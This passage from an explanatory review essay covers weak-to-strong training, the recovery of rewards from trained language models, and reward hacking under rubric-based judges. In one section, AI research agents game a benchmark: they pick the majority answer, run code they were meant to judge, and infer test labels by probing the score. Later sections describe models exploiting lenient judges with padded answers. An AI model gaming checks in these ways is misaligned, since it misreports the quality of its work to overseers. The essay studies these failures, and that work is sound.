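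They explain the pattern by *complementary knowledge*, meaning that the supervisor knows some things that the student doesn't. The supervisors in this experiment were weak only in size. After fine-tuning, their average accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 75.1% for the students before training. Training on the supervisors' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, while copies of the students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%.

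Goel and colleagues tried to separate what the students already knew from what they learned from the supervisor by looking at test questions on which the supervisor and the copy trained on correct labels gave different answers. The student was right 71.9% of the time when only the copy was right, and 42.2% of the time when only the supervisor was right. Goel and colleagues argue that the 42.2% can only come from knowledge passed on by the supervisor, since even correct labels had not taught the copy those answers. But models that differ only in their random seed also miss different questions, so a student could get some of these right by chance. Training a second copy on correct labels with a different seed would show how many.

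Because these tasks have two choices, we can also use the same figures to see which model the student resembled. It gave the copy's answer 71.9% of the time in the first group and 57.8% in the second. Where the two models disagreed, the copy, a strong model that had never seen the supervisor's labels, predicted the student's answers better than the supervisor did.

A supervisor and its student can also share errors that neither got from the other. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of hard questions and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after correcting for accuracy. They compared only models from different developers, to make it less likely that the similarity came from one model training on another's outputs. To show that a supervisor has passed on its errors, researchers therefore need to measure how similar the two models were before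 training, or use a control student with a different supervisor, as Stanton and colleagues did.

### Errors that a student filters out

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explain geometrically why a student would copy some errors and not others when the task is to predict a number, such as a house price. They treat each possible set of predictions as a point, and the average squared difference between two sets as the squared distance between their points. A student can reach only some of these points. If training changes only the weights on its fixed internal features, the points it can reach are exactly the weighted sums of those features.

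Training on the supervisor's labels moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, Pythagoras's theorem for such projections gives

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. For weighted sums of fixed features, the two sides are equal. The student improves by exactly the part of the supervisor's labels that it fails to fit.

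Suppose the supervisor's error has size 2 in a direction that the student can represent and size 1 in a direction, at right angles to the first, that it cannot. The supervisor's squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. The student cannot reproduce the second part, so it inherits a squared error of 4. If we swap the two sizes, the supervisor's squared error is still 5, but the student inherits only 1. Two equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce students whose inherited squared errors differ by a factor of four. For instance, if a supervisor overprices houses listed on a Friday, a student whose features carry no information about the day would not inherit that error.

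The result assumes squared error, a convex set of reachable predictions (any weighted average of two of them is also reachable), and a student that finds the best fit to the labels. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version for finite data and for cases where the student can come close to the truth but not match it exactly. In their experiments, the students' gains closely matched the misfit.

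*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extended the theory to several supervisors and to students that cannot represent the whole truth. Suppose the part of the truth that a student cannot represent has a squared size of 2. The student's error is then at least 2 under any supervisor. With the same supervisor errors as before, the student's total error is 3 if it cannot represent the larger one, and 6 if it cannot represent the smaller one. In the second case, the student is worse than its supervisor, whose error is 5.

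Li and Cai also show that knowing everything about the supervisor's labels and how the student learns isn't enough to tell whether the student will improve on the supervisor. Let *u*, *z* and *v* be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The supervisor's labels are 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*.

| True answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
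|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, the labels and the student are the same in both rows. We need correct answers to determine which row applies, and Li and Cai calculate how many.

This is also the best case so far for learning about a student from its supervisor. Anyone who knows the labelling formula and which coin flips the student can use can work out the student's answer to every input. But someone who knows only the formula can't tell which part of it the student will drop. In a large network, the fixed features would come from unreadable weights.

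Developers also usually train more than the final weights, which Li and Cai's theory doesn't cover. The theory assumes squared error and a *linear learner*, meaning that if a student is trained on a weighted mixture of two supervisors' labels, its predictions are the same weighted mixture of those it would have learned from each supervisor alone. Ordinary fine-tuning breaks the linearity assumption, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies weak-to-strong training in students that learn their features, and notes that much of the earlier theory covers only linear models.

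The simple geometric picture also seems to conflict with the OpenAI finding by Burns and colleagues that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. In that picture, adding features lets a student represent more of those errors, so it should copy more of them. One possible explanation is that the OpenAI students trained on limited data for a short time, so they never got close to the best fit.

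Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that has the same features and training rule as its supervisor and trains until it fits every label. The student can still beat the supervisor, but only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels, it learns too little, and with too many, it also learns the supervisor's noise. In a second model, where the student is wider, more labels can help. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proves that a student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels when the mix of groups in the supervisor's training data differs from the mix in the data it labels. Nobody could learn the number of labels or the mix of groups by reading the supervisor, yet both can affect whether the student improves.

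### A higher score from automated research

In April 2026, Anthropic reported much higher scores from AI agents that searched for better ways to train the student. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters as the supervisor and one with 4 billion as the student. The task was to choose the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

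The best method also worked on other tasks, though less reliably. It scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse.

The researchers then tried one idea at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. The score on new data rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but according to the full study it had scored 0.78, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect the idea didn't work because they drew out the large model's own preferences too crudely.

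Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects tuning to the test questions. The results on maths and code are therefore better evidence that the method works.

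A follow-up on a different problem had more success with larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used.

A better score on any of these tests doesn't mean that we understand the student better. PGR compares accuracies, so it doesn't show which questions the student gets wrong, which parts of the input it relies on or how it reaches its answers. It doesn't even show how much the supervisor contributed. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), one supervisor was right on 52.6% of general-knowledge questions, while a student with 14 billion parameters was right on 79.4% before any training on the task. The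 student reached 87.0% when trained on correct labels, so by the OpenAI formula it already had a PGR of 0.78 before training. *Trust Functions* avoids this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student. A high starting score can't explain Anthropic's result, because most of the simpler methods in that study scored only about 0.2.

Many of the better methods also reduce the supervisor's share of what the student learns from. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to judge from the supervisor's internal states which of its labels were correct, and kept only the most trustworthy ones. On general knowledge, about 98% of the kept labels were right, and the student scored 87.1%. Looking inside the supervisor clearly helped, but it did so by removing nearly all of the supervisor's errors from the training data, so those errors were then of very little use for understanding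 the student.

The Anthropic agents relied heavily on the student. One method, which scored 0.93, searches the student's internal states for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones, and uses the supervisor's labels to decide which end means "better". It gives more weight to examples where the direction and the labels agree, then adjusts the student to pick the same reply regardless of the order in which the two appear. Another method, which scored 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the student's own predictions. Even a fully readable supervisor would explain only part of such a training signal, because the rest comes from the student, which is the model we want to understand.

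So far, people can follow how these methods work. Wen and colleagues expect that to change if agents optimise only for results, at which point "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to produce ideas that people can follow. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation also leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, so a safety assessment by AI agents could be convincing but badly wrong.

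A higher PGR also lowers the maximum possible agreement between student and supervisor. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the best possible student 90%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 is right about 67% of the time and can agree with its supervisor on at most 93% of questions. At a PGR of 0.97, the student is right about 89% of the time and can agree on at most 71%.

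## A reward that is a list of words, and attempts to read it back from the model

The supervisors in the weak-to-strong experiments were unreadable networks. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) used a supervisor that anyone can read in full, a list of words with a score for each. A model trained on it earns more reward for writing more positive words.

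The list is VADER, a sentiment lexicon. Ten people rated each word from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the lexicon records the average. The reward for a text *s* is

reward(s) = (1/5) · Σ V(word), limited to between −10 and +10,

where *V* is a word's score and words outside the list count for nothing. Take the sentence "The acting was great, but the ending was dreadful." "Great" scores 3.1 and "dreadful" −1.9, which gives a total of 1.2 and a reward of 0.24. If the reviewer adds that the plot was boring (−1.3), the reward drops to −0.02. A reader can also see what the formula misses. It ignores word order, so "far from dreadful" costs as much as "dreadful", and a text that repeats "great" seventeen times earns the maximum.

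Marks and colleagues used this reward to train three small language models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, whose names give their size in millions of parameters. Each model continued the openings of film reviews. It received the reward for the opening and continuation together, minus a penalty for drifting from what the original model would have written. The researchers then tried to read the word scores back from the trained model's internal states. They use the term *learned feedback patterns* for the changes in those states that training causes and that improve the model's results on the training task.

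### From internal states to word scores

They first compared each model's weights before and after training and chose the five feed-forward layers that had changed most. Pythia-70m has only six layers, so this excluded just one of them.

They trained a sparse autoencoder on each chosen layer. This is a small network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as criticism of a film.

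Next they took review sentences containing a word from the lexicon and swapped that word to make three versions, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They ran all three through the model and measured how far the features for "great" were from those for "okay". They treated this distance, rescaled to the range of the reward, as the model's implicit reward for "great". They did the same for "awful" but made the result negative. They then trained a linear regression, the probe, to predict these signed distances from the features, and compared its predictions with the true scores.

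A distance is never negative, so measuring distances in the model gave only the size of each estimate. The researchers supplied the sign, since they already knew which word in each trio was positive. The size is also an uncertain guide to reward, because two words can be far apart inside a model for other reasons, such as one being much rarer.

### The right sign in the wrong order

Marks and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the probe's ordering of words matched the lexicon's. Tau is the share of word pairs that the two put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A perfect match scores 1 and a random order scores about 0.

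| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Regression with random weights | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

Only the result for Pythia-160m is statistically significant, and its tau of 0.093 means that the probe ordered about 55 of every 100 pairs correctly. For GPT-Neo-125m, the figure is about 51. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, but they made some odd mistakes. For GPT-Neo-125m, the probe predicted 1.0 for "great" and −0.81 for "precious", which score 3.1 and 2.7 in the lexicon.

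These two sets of results are hard to reconcile. A probe that gets the sign right this often on an evenly mixed list will rank most positive words above most negative ones, which should give a tau of about 0.3 even if it orders words of the same sign at random. The p-values, which depend on the number of words, suggest that the full comparison used roughly 300 to 400 words and that a separate comparison of only negative words used 125 to 150. The low tau values are therefore probably not due to a list made up almost entirely of positive words. Sign accuracy and tau may have been measured on different words.

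Marks and colleagues also print estimates for thirty words from GPT-Neo-125m, which have a tau of about 0.5. Many of these words are opposites, such as "friend" and "foe", so they are not a typical sample. Among the sixteen positive words, the probe put 48 pairs in the right order and 54 in the wrong order. So in this sample, the probe recovered whether a word was positive but almost nothing about how positive it was.

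### Is the probe at fault, or the model?

Marks and colleagues offer two explanations for the low correlations. One is that a linear regression on five layers, trained on unbalanced data, may be too crude to recover individual word scores even from a model that learned them well. The other is that the models did not learn the scores. Their evidence for the second is that the estimates for Pythia-160m were closer to the lexicon's scores for words that the trained model produced more often.

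We would expect this from reinforcement learning, because the reward can only teach a model about words it writes. If GPT-Neo-125m never wrote "precious" during training, the word's score of 2.7 could not have affected how often the model chose it. The estimate of −0.81 might then be accurate for the model even though it doesn't match the lexicon. But frequent words are also easier for a probe, which may have seen more examples of them, so the finding fits both explanations.

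Training the same probe directly on the VADER scores would help separate them. If the probe still couldn't predict the scores of new words, the likely problem would be the probe or the features. It would also help to check, without the probe, whether training raised each word's probability in line with its score.

The only baseline for the correlations was the regression with random weights, which tells us little, because random numbers should not match the lexicon. A more useful baseline would be the same probe fitted to each model before it received any reward. Language models learn the difference between "great" and "awful" from ordinary text, so the original models might have given the right signs just as often.

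In an earlier write-up, Marks and colleagues did compare a model before and after training, but the reward came from a sentiment classifier. GPT-4 described 50 features from each version of Pythia-70m. In the trained model, 21 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the original. The researchers acknowledged that this could not show that the model had internalised the reward. They also doubted that 13 of the original model's features were really about film opinions, and suspected that GPT-4 described them that way because all the sample texts were film reviews.

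The lexicon study used GPT-4 in a similar way, to pick out features related to the training task. These were active in 14% to 20% of the cases where the probe predicted a strong positive reward, compared with 4% to 9% for the average feature. A feature that responds to any film review would also be active more often than average in these cases. Switching the chosen features off lowered average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but left it at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m.

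The essay *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes a cleaner comparison, though it studies a different reward. It runs the same completions through a trained model and a frozen copy of the original, so any difference in their activations must come from training.

### Near-perfect accuracy on coarser tasks

Marks and colleagues also trained models on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In one task, the preferred reply was the more helpful and harmless of the two, and in the other, it was the more toxic one. The probe now only had to classify activations as positive or negative. It was right at least 99.8% of the time for all four models on both tasks.

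The text alone could explain this. The researchers used another language model, Llama 3 8B, to grade replies for toxicity, danger and bias, and generated positive, neutral and negative rewrites to test the probe on. Rewrites made to differ in this way are probably easy to tell apart, and a model's activations reflect the text it is given whether or not it was trained on a reward.

The results for opposite rewards also suggest that the probes' accuracy comes from the text. Accuracy was 99.9% to 100% for models trained to be harmless and 99.8% to 99.9% for models trained to be toxic. For the toxic models, the researchers swapped the labels, so that toxic text counted as positive. Trained on these labels, a probe that detected only whether the text was toxic would do equally well in both cases, so the accuracy cannot show which kind of text a model was rewarded for.

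### Inferring the reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews its role in training language models, where developers need to build reward models from human data. A few researchers have instead used it to work out what already trained models were rewarded for.

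Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues began *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) with a reward almost as simple as the VADER list. They rewarded Pythia-70M for completing sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]" with adjectives from a non-toxic list, and penalized it for using adjectives from a toxic list. They then searched for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic sentences above the original model's toxic ones. The recovered reward had a Kendall's tau of 0.40 with the true one. This figure is not directly comparable with the VADER results, because the adjectives fall into only two groups. With so many ties, even a perfect separation would score about 0.7 by the usual formula.

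In the main experiment, a toxicity classifier supplied the reward for Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the model's internal features, and the fitting procedure penalised it more heavily when it scored a toxic text above a non-toxic one. The recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

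New models trained on the recovered rewards were about as toxic as those trained on the true reward. On one benchmark, the smaller model's chance of toxic output was 12.4% before reward training, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%, so even the true reward had little effect.

These results don't show that the method found the reward the models were trained on. The recovered rewards were slightly better than the true one at classifying toxic text, so they weren't exact copies of it. The method also used a pool of 1,500 sentences from a dataset already labelled for toxicity, and Joselowitz and colleagues describe the aim as learning from "perfect demonstrations". Much of the recovered rewards' ability to classify toxic text may have come from those labels instead of from the models'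 behaviour.

### Picking out the trained model's reply

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, make a more direct comparison between a model's behaviour before and after training. For each prompt, they collect one reply from the trained model and four from the original. They then train a new network to give each reply a score *R*, and turn the scores into the probability that reply *i* came from the trained model:

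P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ).

To succeed, the network must give high scores to whatever training made more common. In theory, this recovers the reward, because a model that has fully adapted to a reward *R* while staying close to its original behaviour follows

trained(y | x) = original(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* a reply, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original. *Z* is a number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

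R(x, y) = β · log(trained(y | x) / original(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

A reply that training made more likely must have had a higher reward than one it made less likely. Real training usually stops before a model has fully adapted, so the reward recovered from the model reflects how far training got as well as what it rewarded.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but it is the maximum in their detailed results.) The recovered and true rewards gave the same reply the higher score in 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs.

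They also trained new models on the recovered rewards and had GPT-4 compare their replies with those of the models trained on the true rewards. The new models won 45.8% to 49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In a separate comparison, a method that trains directly on the two models' replies, without producing a separate reward, did slightly better, winning 49.6% against 48.1%.

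This experiment shows that researchers can approximate a known reward, but it shows nothing about readable rewards, because all five reward models were large networks. The recovered reward is also hard to read, because it is a network with 98 million parameters. Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to split its score into contributions from separate features. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 features associated with the fault, which they grouped under headings such as restating points and adding needless caveats. The search needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

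*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) recovers rewards as readable computer code, but its tests used simulated control tasks and phone apps instead of a language model's training reward.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a model continues "The film was" with "great" half the time and "awful" half the time. After training, it writes "great" 80% of the time. If β is 1, the formula above gives exactly this result for each of these rewards:

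| Reward for "great" | Reward for "awful" | What the reward seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | Encourages praise |
| 0 | −1.39 | Discourages complaint |
| 101.39 | 100 | Approves of both words |

Only the gap between the two scores affects behaviour, and the size of the gap inferred from that behaviour depends on β. With a β of 2, the gap would have to be 2.77. An observer who doesn't know β can therefore tell that training favoured "great" over "awful", but not by how much or whether it penalised "awful".

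The VADER reward has such an alternative, a rule that scores only the continuation. The actual reward also counts the words in the opening of the review, but the model did not write those, so they add the same amount to the score of every possible continuation. Unless the total reaches the limit of 10 or −10, both rules favour the same behaviour, and nobody could tell from that behaviour which one the researchers had used.

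Joselowitz and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in practice. They saved the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight versions classified toxicity about equally well but scored the texts differently. Some gave large penalties to toxic text, and others gave large rewards to non-toxic text. A single classifier had supplied the original reward, so these differences come from the method rather than from differences between people. The researchers nonetheless see the variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference.

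More data removes only some of the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited observations (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). The reward for a situation that never arises, such as a word the model never writes, can take any value. In tasks with several steps, a reward can also include a bonus for reaching a situation and a matching penalty for leaving it, without changing which behaviour is best.

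Skalse and colleagues also show that two rewards can fit the observed behaviour equally well in one environment and disagree in another. Suppose half the users answer a chatbot's question politely and half rudely. One reward gives 1 point for either answer, and another gives 2 for a polite answer and 0 for a rude one. Asking the question earns 1 point on average under both, so both favour the same behaviour. If all users become polite, the question earns 1 point under the first reward and 2 under the second, so a chatbot trained on the second might ask it far more often. They prove that a recovered reward can be almost completely unconstrained wherever the chances of what happens next have changed.

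The ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone training another model to behave like the first on similar prompts may not care which of these rewards she uses. The ambiguity matters much more if she uses the reward to predict the model's behaviour in a new setting, or claims that it shows what goal the model learned. Even an exact match with the training reward would not establish the model's goal, since models with different goals can earn the same reward.

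### Keeping track of the possible rewards

One response is to report all the plausible rewards instead of choosing one. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Insights from the Inverse*, treats the reward as a weighted sum of fixed text features. The method starts with a wide range of possible weights and narrows it over five rounds, using pairs of replies from the trained and original models. On a helpfulness task, the resulting reward predicted the preferred reply in about 73% of pairs for both Llama models tested, with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

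In their toxicity experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward after the first round, and it learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

The method also indicates where its reward is unreliable. Its uncertainty rose almost exactly in line with a text's distance from the training examples (a correlation of 0.989). Much of this follows from the mathematics, because unusually large feature values automatically produce more uncertainty in a weighted sum with uncertain weights. A narrow range of weights also shows only that few weighted sums of those features fit the data, and the true reward may depend on something the features leave out.

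A readable supervisor makes the problem easier because an auditor with the VADER list doesn't have to choose among all the rewards that fit. She can use the formula to calculate how much the ratio of "great" to "good" after a given opening should differ between the original model and a fully adapted one, then check by counting those words in the models' outputs.

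## Written rubrics as rewards

A list of scored words can't tell whether medical advice is sound. To reward that, developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, often specific to one question. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count interpretability among the main reasons for using rubrics, because people can read the criteria behind a score. A second language model, the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

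reward = Σ wₖ · gₖ / Σ wₖ,

where *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *gₖ* is 1 if the judge says yes and 0 if it says no.

### Scoring one answer

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The table shows six of the rubric's 16 criteria in shortened form, with weights made up for this example. The short answer gives the most common ages as 1 to 4, with a peak at 2 to 3. The long answer adds a section on older children and a numbered list of anatomical reasons.

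| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is most common at ages 1 to 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the peak as 2 to 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists three or more anatomical factors | 3 | No | Yes |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses the phrase "ligament laxity" | 2 | No | Yes |
| Is brief and direct | 2 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 11/18 = 0.61 | 16/18 = 0.89 |

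An age range would answer the question, but the long answer scores much higher. In the full rubric, 14 criteria reward an answer for including something, and two reward it for keeping to the point.

Anyone can read the criteria, the weights and the formula, but not how the judge reaches each yes or no. That matters because judges apply the same text differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, and in nearly all the disagreements it passed a criterion that the majority failed. The student learns from the judge's verdicts, so its supervisor is the rubric and the judge together.

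### When the judge is wrong

In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI wanted to separate hacking that exploits the judge's mistakes from hacking that exploits gaps in the rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four main runs, using each of two prompt sets (12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts) once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. For each prompt, the student wrote 16 answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The student never saw the rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the student's answers to test prompts with the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from the judges.

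Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly passed by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Someone reading the rubric could identify the two-part criteria as risky, but would have to test the judge to learn how often it passes answers that meet only one part.

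### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. On a scale of 1 to 7, the panel's average rating for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but its ratings fell from 4.9 to 4.0 for factual correctness, from 5.9 to 4.8 for relevance, and from 5.7 to 2.8 for conciseness. The answers contained more false claims, probably in large part because they contained more claims. When the model met more of the criteria that called for including something, it tended to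 make more false claims, but the share of its claims that were false did not tend to rise.

The judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that such instructions can greatly change the judges' verdicts. One of its trained models wrote answers of about 6,700 characters, compared with 2,400 for the untrained model. It beat the untrained model on 20.7% of prompts under the Scale AI instructions and on 88.6% under a different set. The paper did not report a result under the second set for a model trained on an ordinary rubric reward. How much worse the answers became therefore depends partly on what the judges are told to value, but the increase in length does not.

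### What a careful reader could have predicted

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that called for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that called for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Under such a rubric, adding a fact or disclaimer may earn credit and will rarely lose any. A careful reader could have predicted that answers would get longer, as they did in all four runs.

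The size of the change was much harder to predict. With the same medical rubrics, answers became 2.8 times as long under the strong judge and 4.1 times as long under the weak one. In science, the figures were 1.6 and 2.4. The weights were not a good guide to size either, as the medical results with the strong judge show:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
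|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Leaving something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Checked correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |

Safety disclaimers increased the most, although they carried only 8.4% of the weight. A model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer, whereas each specific statement requires a different piece of knowledge. A reader who considered how easy each criterion is to meet would have predicted the changes better than one who considered only the weights. The reward also gave credit for leaving things out, yet the student did this less often after training. To predict that, the reader would have had to see that adding material to meet other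 criteria would violate these.

Predictions about particular answers would have been even less accurate. After training, the student met only 42.5%, by weight, of the criteria that rewarded including something, so anyone who assumed that a rewarded statement would appear in a given answer would have been wrong more often than right. The student could have met many more criteria with the rubric in its prompt. Adding the rubric raised the panel's score for the untrained model from 25% to 75% of the available medical credit, while training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%.

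It is also hard to predict when hacking will become common. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, and recorded the first step at which at least half of a student's answers exploited one. This step varied between repeated runs, and changing the learning rate or task order could shift it even with the same starting model. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical step for new training setups with an error of 11.3%. The simulator needed data from those earlier runs as well as knowledge of the loophole.

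This reading of the medical rubrics benefits from hindsight. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria to explain a result they already had, and they describe their evidence for the explanation as correlational. A fair test of foresight would require people to write down their predictions before training starts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the rubric reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as the reward moved when an answer was reworded without changing its meaning. These measurements need no training, but the researchers chose edits that resembled what trained models do, so the test still relies partly on hindsight. They also had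 to run the judge, not just read the text.

The trained models behaved much as the edits suggested. Asked about a baby with a fever, one wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care. But the edits were a poor guide to whether answers would get better or worse. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and 18.9 in creative and other writing tasks. After training, the score for appropriateness, which measures how well an answer suits the user's request, fell by 28.9 points in medicine but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not explain the improvement in writing.

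How a rubric combines its criteria also affects what the model learns. With a weighted average, a model can make up for missing the crucial advice by meeting several easy criteria. The researchers kept the wording of every medical criterion but put the criteria into groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Appropriateness was 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training on the weighted average and 34.9 after training on the groups. Making the answers 42% shorter while keeping the weighted average raised appropriateness only to 27.1. Anyone predicting the student's behaviour therefore has to consider how the criteria are combined, and that rule is as readable as the criteria.

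### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, they removed a random part of each rubric, often about half, and scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria. As a result, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns credit only some of the time.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The researchers tracked the gap between the two judges' scores and the *overclaim fraction*, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected.

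For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on full medical rubrics, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. The training judge being too lenient by a constant amount could not explain why one score fell as the other rose, because the gap would have stayed the same. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge may have become less accurate as the answers changed.

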